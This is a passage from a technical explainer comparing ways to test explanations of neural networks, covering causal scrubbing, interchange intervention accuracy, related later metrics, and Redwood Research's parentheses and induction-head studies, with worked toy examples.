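| Robin | bird | bird | mammal | 0 | 1 |
| Penguin | bird | mammal | bird | 1 | 0 |
| Trout | fish | fish | reptile | 0 | 1 |
| Eel | fish | reptile | fish | 1 | 0 |

Every answer has changed, but the average loss is 0.5 both before and after. In half of all runs an animal draws its own activation and nothing changes, so the average over many runs is also 0.5. With shuffled labels, "bird" and "fish" would each be right half the time and "mammal" and "reptile" would never be right, so the average loss would be 0.75. Loss recovered is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5), or 100%.

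There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source animal for IIA. In each case, the high-level model outputs the source's true group, and the network outputs its usual answer for the source. They agree only when the source is the robin or the trout, which is 8 of the 16 cases, so IIA is 50%. The largest consistent set contains the robin and the trout and also scores 50%.

These last two scores can differ. Suppose instead that the network and the high-level model agreed on all four animals when nobody intervened, but that interventions failed in one direction for each of the six pairs of animals. IIA would rise to 10/16, or 62.5%, while the largest consistent set would shrink to a single animal, or 25%.

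### Cancellation

The researchers who tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs called this problem cancellation. Scrubbing makes some predictions better and others worse, and these changes offset each other in the average. Their digit-adding graph never made a mistake, so scrubbing could only make its predictions worse. They then built graphs that did make mistakes.

One of these graphs receives three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1. It should output the sum, but always adds 2 too many. The researchers tested the false hypothesis that the final number doesn't matter:

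| Input | Correct sum | Graph's output | Output after swapping the final number | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 2, −1 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, 7, 2, 1 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

Half of the random draws leave the final number unchanged, with an error of 2. A quarter raise the error to 4, and a quarter lower it to 0, so the average stays at 2. Shuffling the labels gave an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss.

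In a simpler example, the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The graph returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first. The graph is wrong half the time both before and after scrubbing. The researchers counted this as full recovery, but shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero. The example still shows that the average error can stay the same even when the explanation is completely wrong, but the graph with the offset is better evidence against the score.

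The researchers thought cancellation was more likely when a network does poorly on its task, because there is more room for accidental improvement. They recommended checking the loss on each input, which would expose the cancellation in both examples. Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing this.

A network's output can change without changing the loss on that input. If the right answer is 10, outputs of 8 and 12 have the same error. A commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original network's, which would also detect this kind of change. Shlegeris's idea of looking for the most damaging permitted swaps would help too. In the graph with the offset, an adversary could always set the final number to 1, which the false hypothesis allows. The error would then be 4 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, raising the average from 2 to 3.

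### When the average is what needs explaining

Redwood replies that researchers sometimes want to explain an average, and that a test shouldn't require them to explain more. Suppose a network stores two unrelated quantities, u and v, in the same neuron, so that its estimate of u is off by a tenth of v. If u is 3 and v is 2, the estimate is 3.2. A researcher might explain how the network finds u and treat the interference from v as noise. Scrubbing could then take v from another input where it is −2, which changes the estimate to 2.8 but leaves the size of the error at 0.2.

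A score that compared individual predictions would penalise this explanation for leaving out the noise. By the same standard, a researcher would have to explain every output of an untrained network with random weights, even though it does nothing interesting. Redwood also hoped that knowing why a network does well on its test data would let people predict whether it will do well elsewhere, and the details of the noise probably won't help with that.

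A critic in the same discussion drew the opposite conclusion from this aim, arguing that a part of the network with no net effect on the test data might be crucial on new data. For instance, memorised answers left over from early training might help as often as they hurt on one dataset and cause constant errors on another. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this part.

Redwood's argument is convincing when the ignored part is noise, but the average alone doesn't show whether it is. In the graph with the offset, the final number affects the output in a regular way, and its effect would be far larger on data where it was 50 or −50. Computing the average already requires the loss on every run, so researchers can report the individual changes with little extra work and then argue about whether they matter.

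### Why a middling score is hard to read

A few months after causal scrubbing appeared, one of its authors wrote in a comment under Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but Redwood's explanations had received scores such as 20% and 50%. The author couldn't tell whether these were basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing, and thought they might be good enough for use in AI alignment or so incomplete as to be nearly useless.

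One difficulty is that the scale depends on the task. Suppose the toy network that checks whether x1 or x2 exceeds 3 is always right, and each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A researcher correctly pairs "x2 exceeds 3" with B but mistakenly pairs "x1 exceeds 3" with C, which has no effect on the output.

When the researcher swaps C to measure IIA, the network's output never changes. The high-level model's output changes only if x2 is 3 or less on the base input (probability 0.4) and the two inputs differ on whether x1 exceeds 3 (probability 0.48). The outputs therefore disagree in 0.4 × 0.48 = 19.2% of swaps, and IIA is about 81%.

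Causal scrubbing treats the real node A as unimportant under this hypothesis and gives it a random activation. The network then errs in 19.2% of runs, the same rate as before. With shuffled labels it would err in 26.9% of runs, because 84% of the correct answers are "true" and most shuffled labels still match. If we use the error rate as the loss, the loss recovered is (26.9 − 19.2) / 26.9, or about 29%.

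The same mistake scores 81% on one scale and 29% on the other, although the failure rate is identical. The largest consistent set gives a third figure, 60%, because the swap never matters among inputs where x2 exceeds 3. To interpret an IIA of 81%, a reader needs to know what a node with no influence would have scored. Researchers can also report results separately for the swaps that should change the answer, all of which the hypothesis fails in this example.

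A more specific hypothesis also tends to score lower than a vague one, even if their claims are equally accurate, because it usually permits more swaps. Redwood Research saw this with the parentheses network, where the score fell as the hypothesis specified more of the computation.

One author, who was unsure what the scores meant, proposed judging explanations by their usefulness. Researchers could search for explanations with high scores, then check whether these help them construct inputs that fool the network or tell apart two mechanisms it uses. Developers already do this with language models, which they train to predict text but judge largely by whether they produce good text.

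### Finding the inputs where a hypothesis works

Li and colleagues, a group that includes Icard and Geiger, returned in 2026 to the idea of consistent sets. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the hypothesis and not the network.
2. Find a part of the network that might hold a high-level variable, for example with DAS.
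3. Swap between every pair of inputs and join the pairs that succeed in both directions. Search for a large set in which at least 98% of pairs are joined, and put the remaining inputs in another group.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine the features it uses.

The 98% threshold prevents a few failures from breaking up an otherwise coherent group and makes the search practical. The algorithm starts from each of the ten inputs with the most successful pairings, adds one input at a time, and keeps the largest group it finds.

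Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small they had trained on a logic task. Each input is a row of six symbols. Three comparisons, o1, o2 and o3, each involve two of the symbols and are each true half the time. The answer is "true" if o1 and o2 are both true or if o3 is true. The network was right 99.7% of the time. The researchers deliberately began with a poor hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a place partway through the network where swaps for this variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

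The consistent group contained mainly inputs where "o1 and o2" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals o3, so this part of the network seemed to hold only o3. Swapping o3 alone would give the wrong result only when o3 is false on the source input and the two inputs differ on "o1 and o2". These conditions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.375, so the expected IIA is 1 − 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.81. The measured value is close to this, which supports the explanation.

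The researchers then added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a variable and repeated the process, which led them to split it into o1 and o2. This gave them the full formula, "(o1 and o2) or o3". They could also rule out the formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", even though it gives the same answer as the full formula on every input.

They also applied the method to larger models. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and prompted it for the name of the person who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern by checking each position by hand. A classifier that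 used the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

Li and colleagues tested a set of directions in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping two cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues concluded that the directions did not represent language in general.

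A consistent set can therefore be large because the hypothesis is right about those inputs, or because it predicts that nothing will change. Researchers have to look at what the inputs have in common to tell which reason applies. The method also needs a task and a candidate hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on hypotheses about a single variable.

### How certain the score is

Researchers usually estimate a score from a sample of swaps, so the result depends partly on chance. Asiaee (2026) builds directly on Stanford's framework in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treating IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps, and calculates how far off that estimate could be.

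If a researcher decides in advance to run n swaps, a standard formula gives a margin of error that holds with 95% confidence:

margin = √(ln 40 / 2n).

For 1,000 swaps, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points on either side. But researchers often check the results as they go and stop when the score looks good, which makes this margin too narrow. A confidence sequence corrects for this by giving a range after every swap, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value. With the simplest version in the paper, the margin after 1,000 swaps is about 9.5 points.

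A more efficient version tests each possible value of the true score by imagining a gambler who repeatedly bets that the value is wrong. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method rules out a value once the gambler has done this, and the remaining values form the range for the true score. The range narrows much faster when results vary little from swap to swap, and Asiaee's experiments needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

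One experiment tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version kept some of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer, and each test swapped a random selection of those neurons between two images. For one version with 256 neurons, agreement was about 99% when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and about 69% when the chance was 50%. Because agreement can depend this much on the swaps, an IIA means little unless the researcher also reports how they were chosen. With the 10% chance, the betting method needed 64 runs to establish that agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method.

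Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps they expect to fail. The extra failures would make the score too low, so the method gives less weight to swaps that the researcher has made more common. Concentrating on likely failures helps researchers find them, but it can take more runs to confirm a good score. For the same simplified network, the number of runs needed rose from 64 to 131.

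These guarantees cover only the error from sampling. They apply to scores between 0 and 1, so a researcher would have to cap a score such as loss recovered, which can go outside that range. They also cannot show that the score measures the right thing. In the example with the four animals, loss recovered is exactly 100%, and more runs would only make a researcher more certain of that number.

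## Where the two tests disagree, and whether one contains the other

The two tests probably give similar results on most explanations in practice, according to the 2023 comparison that also supplied the example of five copies and a majority vote. But each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Besides the cancellation that averaging allows, the main causes are that causal scrubbing makes only swaps that leave the high-level model's values unchanged and that it treeifies the network.

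### Explanations that only one test accepts

Causal scrubbing always accepts an explanation that copies every value forward, because such an explanation leaves nothing to swap. Stanford's test rejects this explanation because the test compares the explanation's output with the network's. For the toy network, the explanation outputs a bundle of numbers where the network outputs "true".

A researcher could add a final step that works out the answer from the stored numbers. But suppose A now takes its value from (1, 2, 9) while B keeps its value from (5, 6, 7). The final step has to handle this mixture the same way the network does. To get every mixture right, it would have to reproduce the network's own calculation. The resulting model would be no easier to read than the network, but it would make correct predictions, whereas the copying model makes none.

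The tests also disagree in a less artificial case, when two features always occur together. Suppose that throughout the toy network's dataset, x1 exceeds 3 exactly when x2 does. The network computes "A or B", but the hypothesis is "A and B". Scrubbing chooses activations for A and B that match their values on a single item, where both are true or both are false. D therefore never receives one true value and one false value, and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. In Stanford's test, we can run the network on (5, 6, 7) but take A's activation from a run on (1, 2, 9). A is then false and B is true, so the network outputs "true", the high-level model outputs "false", and the hypothesis fails.

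Which verdict is more useful depends on what the explanation is for. The two rules describe the network's behaviour equally well on this dataset, but they make opposite predictions about (5, 2, 7). Anyone who wants to know how the network will handle unfamiliar inputs needs the correct rule.

A commenter who had worked with causal scrubbing thought the comparison had left out an important point, that causal scrubbing specifies which swaps a researcher should make by giving each high-level node the same combinations of inputs as the data do. They added that the ban on swaps that change the high-level model was not fundamental to the method, though nobody had yet written up a version without it.

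Treeification can make scrubbing the stricter test because it mixes more inputs in a single run. A small invented network shows how this can change the result. Its input is two bits, u and v, and the correct answer is v.

- P copies u.
- Q receives P and u. It stays blank if they match and otherwise stores P's bit.
- Y outputs v, but flips it if Q holds a bit that differs from P.

On an ordinary input, P equals u, Q is blank and the network is right. The hypothesis is that the network outputs v and that P and Q hold nothing relevant, so their partners in the high-level model have the same value on every input. The table shows what happens when u is 0 on the base input:

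| Experiment | P as Y receives it | P as Q receives it | u as Q receives it | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | blank | v |
| P from an input where u is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | v |
| Q from an input where u is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | blank | v |
| One scrubbing run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | opposite of v |

Ordinary swaps never cause an error, even if we swap P and Q together, so IIA is 100%. Scrubbing draws the three bits separately. If both bits of the input are random, Q stores a bit in half of all runs, and in half of those runs that bit differs from the P that reaches Y. The network therefore errs in a quarter of all runs. With shuffled labels it would err in half, so the loss recovered is 50%. The nested swaps that *Causal Abstraction* defines would also expose the flip, as would setting P to 0 and Q to 1 by hand.

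The same commenter objected to calling treeification "stricter" and preferred "more expressive", because it lets researchers state more exactly what they think the network does. The example partly supports this. If the researcher leaves P and Q out of the high-level model, scrubbing takes both from the same random input, Q stays blank, and the hypothesis scores 100%. Giving P and Q their own nodes makes the stronger claim that their values would not matter even if different paths carried values from different inputs. But Stanford's test accepts both versions, so scrubbing is stricter about the stronger one.

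### Mistakes that both tests accept

Both tests accept mechanisms in the high-level model that never affect the output. For example, both pass the earlier hypothesis that pairs the idle node C with "x3 is even". Scrubbing passes it because it swaps C only between inputs where x3 has the same parity, and D does not depend on C anyway.

Two models with the same outputs can also differ in their internal steps. One test of causal scrubbing used an artificial graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9, finds their reciprocals and compares those. The hypothesis was that the graph compares the numbers directly. Any two inputs with the same first number also have the same first reciprocal, so the permitted swaps changed nothing. The scrubbed graph made no errors, whereas shuffled labels gave an average error of 0.49.

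*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that IIA cannot distinguish these two models either. If we take the first value from an input where it is 4, the graph receives 1/4 and the high-level model receives 4, but their final comparisons still agree.

Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms that check the intermediate steps as well as the output. They divide the network and its explanation into the same number of steps. For each step i, a map α_i translates the network's activation into a readable value, and a map γ_i translates a readable value back into an activation. Each axiom must hold on a share of at least 1 − ε of inputs:

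1. Prefix equivalence: running the first i steps of the network and translating the result gives the same value as the first i steps of the explanation.
2. Component equivalence: the same is true of step i alone, when the explanation starts from the network's own translated activation.
3. Prefix replaceability: the final output stays the same if the explanation performs the first i steps, γ_i translates the result back, and the network does the rest.
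4. Component replaceability: the final output stays the same if the explanation performs only step i.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each step of the explanation is wrong on 2% of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong on as many as 20%. Fifty steps could be wrong on all of them, so the single-step results no longer guarantee that the whole explanation is right on any input.

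In one case study, Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false. They thought the first half of the network identified the clauses. For this half, α picks the possible clause whose typical activation is closest to the actual activation at each clause, and γ inserts that clause's typical activation. Testing the axioms requires only a set of unlabelled formulas and a standard confidence interval.

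Prefix equivalence catches the invented parity mechanism, as the full definition of causal abstraction does. It catches the reciprocal error only if the researcher's choice of maps is restricted. With no restriction, α can take reciprocals, and the false hypothesis satisfies all four axioms. A linear α can give the correct reciprocal for at most two values. For example, the only linear map that sends 1 to 1 and 1/2 to 2 is α(y) = 3 − 2y, which sends 1/3 to about 2.33 instead of 3. Palumbo and colleagues add that an analyst who wants the complexity in the explanation, and not hidden in the maps, would choose the true hypothesis anyway.

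It is debatable how serious this error is. A reciprocal is another way to write down a number, and both Stanford's test and Redwood's deliberately leave the encoding open. However, the two rules would give different answers on some unfamiliar inputs. Among positive numbers, the larger one always has the smaller reciprocal, but 2 is larger than −1 and also has the larger reciprocal.

The axioms can also miss a faulty explanation when a network computes the same thing at two nodes. Replacing one node with its faulty explanation may not affect the output, because the other node still works. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a further axiom that replaces any set of nodes at once, and note that treeifying both graphs would strengthen it, but they have no efficient way to check the axiom.

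### Is either test stricter overall?

A 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability ranks three approaches by strictness. It puts full causal abstraction first, "locally consistent abstractions" second, and causal scrubbing last, as the most permissive. The approach in the middle translates activations into high-level values, as the axioms do, but checks only one step at a time. If π is the translation, each high-level node must satisfy

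π(the network node computed from its parents) = the high-level node computed from π(its parents).

The review cites the 2023 comparison, which found no such ranking. An explanation that meets the full definition of causal abstraction also passes the one-step check and Stanford's practical test. The comparison concluded only that there are "probably" no other general orderings, because it lacked a counterexample for some pairs of methods.

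One of its cases contradicts the review. Suppose a network computes a number twice and outputs the average, and the explanation mentions only the first copy. On an ordinary input, both copies might hold 6, so the network outputs 6, as the explanation implies, and the one-step check passes. Scrubbing treats the second copy as unimportant and replaces its value with the value from a random input. If that value is 10, the output becomes 8 and the explanation fails. The explanation also fails Stanford's test, because setting the first copy to 10 makes the network output 8 but the high-level model output 10.

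The next table applies all three tests to the examples so far. For the one-step check, every activation comes from a single ordinary run.

| Explanation | Stanford's test | Causal scrubbing | One-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every value forward | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "A and B" in place of "A or B", when A and B always match | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| P and Q have nodes that hold nothing relevant | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
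| Adds a mechanism that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Leaves out one of two duplicate mechanisms | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

For any two of these tests, each accepts something that the other rejects. But scrubbing and Stanford's test agree about the five copies and the majority vote if Stanford's test swaps several nodes at once. When the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, scrubbing lowers the share of "true" outputs from 1/3 to 11/48, so the wrong explanation fails.

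The tests also differ in how heavily they penalise small errors. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the high-level model does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the error on the one-step check is small. But the pendulum's motion is chaotic, so over a long simulation the rounding errors grow until the model's final positions are unrelated to the network's. The explanation therefore fails completely if it is judged by the final positions.

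A stricter test is not always better, because it can require a larger explanation. It could also defeat one proposed use of these methods, which is to learn an explanation of a network's behaviour on normal inputs and raise an alarm when that explanation stops working. If the explanation has to include every mechanism the network might use, it will still work when an abnormal mechanism takes over, so there will be no alarm.

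### Causal scrubbing as a three-variable model

Tests that disagree might still belong to one theory. *Causal Abstraction*, which reached its final journal form in 2025, presents causal scrubbing as a special case of causal abstraction. To do this it builds a new high-level model with three variables. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z records whether someone has scrubbed the network. X and Z both feed into Y:

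- if Z = 0, Y is the network's normal output on X;
- if Z = 1, Y is B(X), where B is the behaviour that scrubbing should preserve.

The map τ sets Z to 0 if every activation is the one the input would normally produce, and to 1 otherwise. The map ω translates any collection of swaps from the scrubbing algorithm into the single intervention "set Z to 1". The three-variable model is then an exact abstraction of the network if the output is B(X) after every possible scrubbing run.

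In the new model, the whole earlier run on the toy network, which combined numbers from five inputs, becomes X = (5, 6, 7), Z = 1 and Y = "true". The model contains neither "x1 exceeds 3" nor the OR. The original hypothesis still determines which swaps the algorithm makes, but the theory now describes how the new model, rather than the hypothesis, relates to the network.

*Causal Abstraction* uses the same three variables for experiments that cut a network down to a small circuit, and a close variant for experiments that erase a concept. It says that ablation studies try to find out whether a network uses a concept, but don't describe how. The construction therefore shows that the theory is broad enough to describe a scrubbing experiment, as it could describe almost any experiment that disturbs a network and measures the output. Passing scrubbing still does not make a hypothesis an abstraction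 of the network. For example, when A and B always match, the hypothesis "A and B" passes scrubbing, but swapping A alone refutes it.

### The two versions of the algorithm

The paper also restates the scrubbing algorithm, and its version differs from Redwood Research's pseudocode in several places:

| Step | Redwood's pseudocode | The restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of random inputs | The dataset D | All possible inputs |
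| Unimportant parents of a node | Share one random input | Each has its own random input |
| Nodes upstream of an unimportant parent | Run normally on that input | Receive further random replacements |
| Important parents of a node | Each has its own input, which must agree on that parent's high-level value | All start from one input, which must agree on the current node's high-level value |
| Several network nodes with one high-level partner | The researcher merges them, so they share an input | Each draws its own input |

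The difference in how the two versions treat important parents looks large but is mostly a matter of timing. Redwood's algorithm draws a new input for a parent before moving to it. The restatement moves to the parent first, and then draws an input that agrees on the parent's value. In the toy network, A and B still end up with separate inputs, each of which preserves the right feature. The restatement makes one additional draw at the output, which leaves the average result unchanged because the new item is as likely to be any member of the dataset as the first one was. (This assumes that both versions draw from the same dataset.)

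The extra replacements upstream matter more. Suppose the unimportant node C subtracts one copy of x3 from another, so C is 0 on every real input. Redwood's algorithm takes C's activation from a normal run, so C is still 0. The restatement might take one copy from an input where x3 is 7 and the other from an input where x3 is 2. C then becomes 5, a value D has never received, and D may fail even though C carries no information. Redwood Research chose resampling so that a replaced component would keep its usual distribution of values, but the restatement doesn't preserve that distribution.

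Separate draws can also break up a representation that several neurons share. Suppose one neuron outputs max(x − y, 0) and another outputs max(y − x, 0). Together they represent whether x and y differ. The inputs (5, 3) and (3, 5) give the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), which both mean "different". The restatement, read literally, can take the first neuron's activation from (3, 5) and the second's from (5, 3). This gives (0, 0), the activation for "same", so a correct hypothesis would fail. In Redwood's version the two neurons form one node, so their activations always come from the same input.

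Drawing from all possible inputs can separate features that happen to coincide in the dataset, as "x1 exceeds 3" and "x1 is even" did in an earlier example. But most possible inputs to a language model are meaningless strings, so the result would no longer concern the behaviour the hypothesis is meant to explain. The notation may leave the dataset implicit.

### Whether the scores match

*Causal Abstraction* describes Redwood's score as the proportion of performance that remains after scrubbing. It equates this with the share of scrubbed runs in which the network's output exactly equals Y in the three-variable model, but the two quantities are not always equal.

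In the earlier example with four animals, loss recovered was 100%. If B is the network's normal answers, only 50% of the scrubbed outputs match B, because an answer matches only when the activation used is the animal's own, which happens half the time. If B is the correct answers, the share of matching outputs is the network's accuracy after scrubbing. When the loss only records right or wrong, this accuracy contains the same information as Redwood's average, but without the comparison to a baseline.

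Exact equality works badly for outputs that vary by degree. Suppose scrubbing slightly changes every probability a network gives and raises its average loss from 0.37 to 0.39. If shuffling the labels gives a loss of 1.37, the loss recovered is (1.37 − 0.39) / (1.37 − 0.37), or 98%. But the share of matching outputs is 0%, because no output is exactly the same.

The theory itself is more flexible than this particular score. Its general definition of approximate abstraction lets a researcher choose the function that compares two states, the distribution of interventions, and the statistic that summarises the results. Let B be the network's normal output again, and let the comparison be

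f after scrubbing − f before scrubbing.

The average of this difference over many runs equals the average of f after scrubbing minus the average before, which is the gap Redwood measures. Increases and decreases cancel, as they do in Redwood's score. Taking the absolute value of each difference would prevent this. The definition also allows a researcher to generate the interventions with Redwood's own pseudocode instead of the restatement.

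With these changes, causal abstraction contains causal scrubbing only in the sense that it can describe Redwood's experiment and its score. Stanford's practical test is one experiment the framework can describe, and passing it does not guarantee passing the scrubbing test. The network with P and Q passes every ordinary swap in Stanford's test but fails the scrubbing test.

### Testing the parts an explanation leaves out

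Later work on causal abstraction has adopted a check much like Redwood's treatment of unimportant nodes. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, observe that existing scores largely take the researcher's word for it that the parts missing from an explanation are irrelevant. Their own score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), tests this. In its "top-down" form, it works as follows:

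1. Choose one or more variables of the high-level model and set them to random values.
2. For each value, pick at random a state of the detailed system that translates to it, and put the system in that state.
3. On some runs, also disturb the variables that the explanation leaves out. Continuous variables receive random noise, whole numbers shift by −1, 0 or 1, and true-or-false variables take random values.
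4. Run both models, translate the detailed result, and measure how far apart they are. Average this over many runs.

The disturbance in step 3 corresponds to nothing in the high-level model, so any effect it has counts as an error. Causal scrubbing treats node C in much the same way, but it replaces C in every run and uses an activation from a real input. Stanford's procedure can also swap a node that has no counterpart in the high-level model, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

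Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known, along with deliberately broken explanations. The systems include a gas of interacting particles, a simulation of the MOS 6502 computer chip, and a transformer that a compiler built from a known program. The researchers compared more than thirty scores for judging explanations, many of which only measure how well an explanation predicts the system's behaviour. The causal scores separated good explanations from bad ones most reliably.

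Six smaller experiments then covered errors that are invisible in ordinary behaviour or appear only under particular interventions. CAE detected all six and IIA detected two. Without step 3, which tests the omitted variables, CAE detected four, so that step accounts for two of the four errors that IIA missed. Other differences between the scores must explain why CAE detected the other two. For example, IIA compares only outputs, while CAE can also score intermediate variables.

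For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a false explanation almost every time. In one series of tests, the compiled transformer ranked a list of numbers, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This happens a tenth of the time in a list of ten. Méloux and colleagues calculated that about 25 interventions would then catch the error with 95% probability. The number needed depended mainly on the error's frequency, with rarer errors needing more, and not on the transformer's complexity.

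Disturbing the omitted variables can also make a broken explanation harder to distinguish from a correct one. This happened in one of the six experiments, which concerned intermediate states that the system cannot normally reach. The noise sometimes pushed the correctly explained system into those states, which raised its error. Using activations from real inputs, as causal scrubbing does, might reduce this problem, though these activations can still form combinations that no single input produces.

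CAE is also harder to apply to a trained network than either of the older tests. Its top-down form requires a map from activations to high-level values and a way to run that map backwards. Interchange interventions do not need such a map. The map is usually unknown for a trained network, and Méloux and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for systems they already understood. They also acknowledge that someone could make a bad explanation pass by choosing a complicated enough map.

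## What the tests found in trained networks

In each of its first two studies with causal scrubbing, Redwood started with a plausible explanation, found it incomplete, and used the score to guide revisions. Stanford researchers found that language models partly follow algorithms taken from linguistics, and that one model closely follows a simple algorithm for checking prices.

### A network that checks parentheses

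The first network Redwood tested reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they balance. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and it is right on 99.99% of the random strings in the study. Redwood's researchers had already taken it apart by hand and thought it used two tests:

- The count test: exactly half of the parentheses are open.
- The horizon test: from any point in the string to its end, no more than half of the parentheses are open.

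A string balances if it passes both.

| String | Share open in the whole string | Largest share open from any point to the end | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| `())` | 1/3 | 1/3 | No, fails the count test |
| `())(` | 1/2 | 1 | No, fails the horizon test |

Redwood Research divided its explanation of the network into three claims. In each head's name, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

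1. Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate whether the string passes the count test and starts with an open parenthesis. Head 2.1 indicates whether it passes the horizon test.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get what they need from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has stored the overall share of open parentheses.
3. Head 2.1 looks at every position and responds if the horizon test fails at any of them.

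| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

An early version of the first claim left out the check for an open parenthesis at the start. The network makes this check, although the algorithm doesn't need it because any string that starts with a closed parenthesis fails one of the other tests. The early version scored 88% and the corrected one 93%. The researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% score alone that anything was wrong.

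For the second claim, the researchers also ran a control that took head 0.0's contribution from a random string. This recovered 84% of the loss, compared with 88% when the contribution came from a string with the right result on the count test. The four-point difference supports the claim that head 0.0 matters here, but most of the 88% would have been recovered even if that claim had been wrong.

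Scrubbing tests the third claim much more strictly. It takes the input to head 2.1 at each position from a different string, chosen by whether it passes the horizon test there. The head reacts to a single sign of imbalance, so one misleading input is enough to change the answer. If each of 40 inputs had an independent 2% chance of being misleading, 55% of runs would contain at least one. The researchers' first attempt scored 77%. They had assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the parentheses from a given point onwards, but it also attends a little to earlier ones. Adjusting the shares to account for this raised the score to 84%.

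The researchers then returned to the 77% version, split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms, and drew the terms from different strings. A more specific hypothesis normally scores lower, but this one scored 84%, apparently because mixing the strings diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. The researchers rejected the improvement because the hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms from one string, which brings the score back to 77%.

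With all three claims together, the shortfall is 28 points, the sum of the 12 points missing with claims 1 and 2 and the 16 missing with claims 1 and 3. The errors seem to accumulate as the explanation covers more of the network. Each run of this final test can mix 51 inputs. The researchers had some evidence that head 1.1 detects certain failures of the horizon test and passes this information to head 2.0. The hypothesis treats that route as irrelevant, so scrubbing destroys it.

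Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably accurate but incomplete. That seems fair for the claims about which of the three heads does what. The claims about how those heads get their information have weaker support, especially for heads 1.0 and 2.0, where the control did nearly as well.

### Induction heads in a small language model

The second study concerned a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no other layers. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* starts from the simple account in the "Harry Potter" example, where the induction head's keys come from a first-layer "previous-token head", which attends one token (a word or piece of a word) back.

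The researchers chose web text that ended in tokens after which this kind of copying tends to be useful. They did not check whether copying gave the right answer in each case, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to copy. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads activations from unrelated text. They used this difference of 0.053 as their scale, so 0% means the explanation preserves none of the induction heads' contribution.

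The simple account recovered 35%. The researchers then tested a series of revisions, scrubbing the head's queries, keys and values separately and then all together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the first layer's average effects | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
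| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first revised hypothesis accounted for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token. This attention changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to rely on the change. Under this hypothesis, the test preserved the average effect of this attention but still took the attention patterns from unrelated text.

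The next revision let the induction heads match several tokens at once. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When it reaches "urs" for the second time, the "D" before it also matches, which makes "ley" a safer prediction. Allowing the queries and keys to use the last three tokens raised the score to 76%.

Three heads in the first layer caused further problems. They attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so an attention pattern from another text points them to the wrong places. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed brought the score to 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific about what they do. The researchers then made it more specific by treating the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, because attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives a first-layer head the same information as attending to the current one.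 They also resumed scrubbing the previous-token head. This hypothesis recovered 86%, the figure Redwood gave in its summary of the study.

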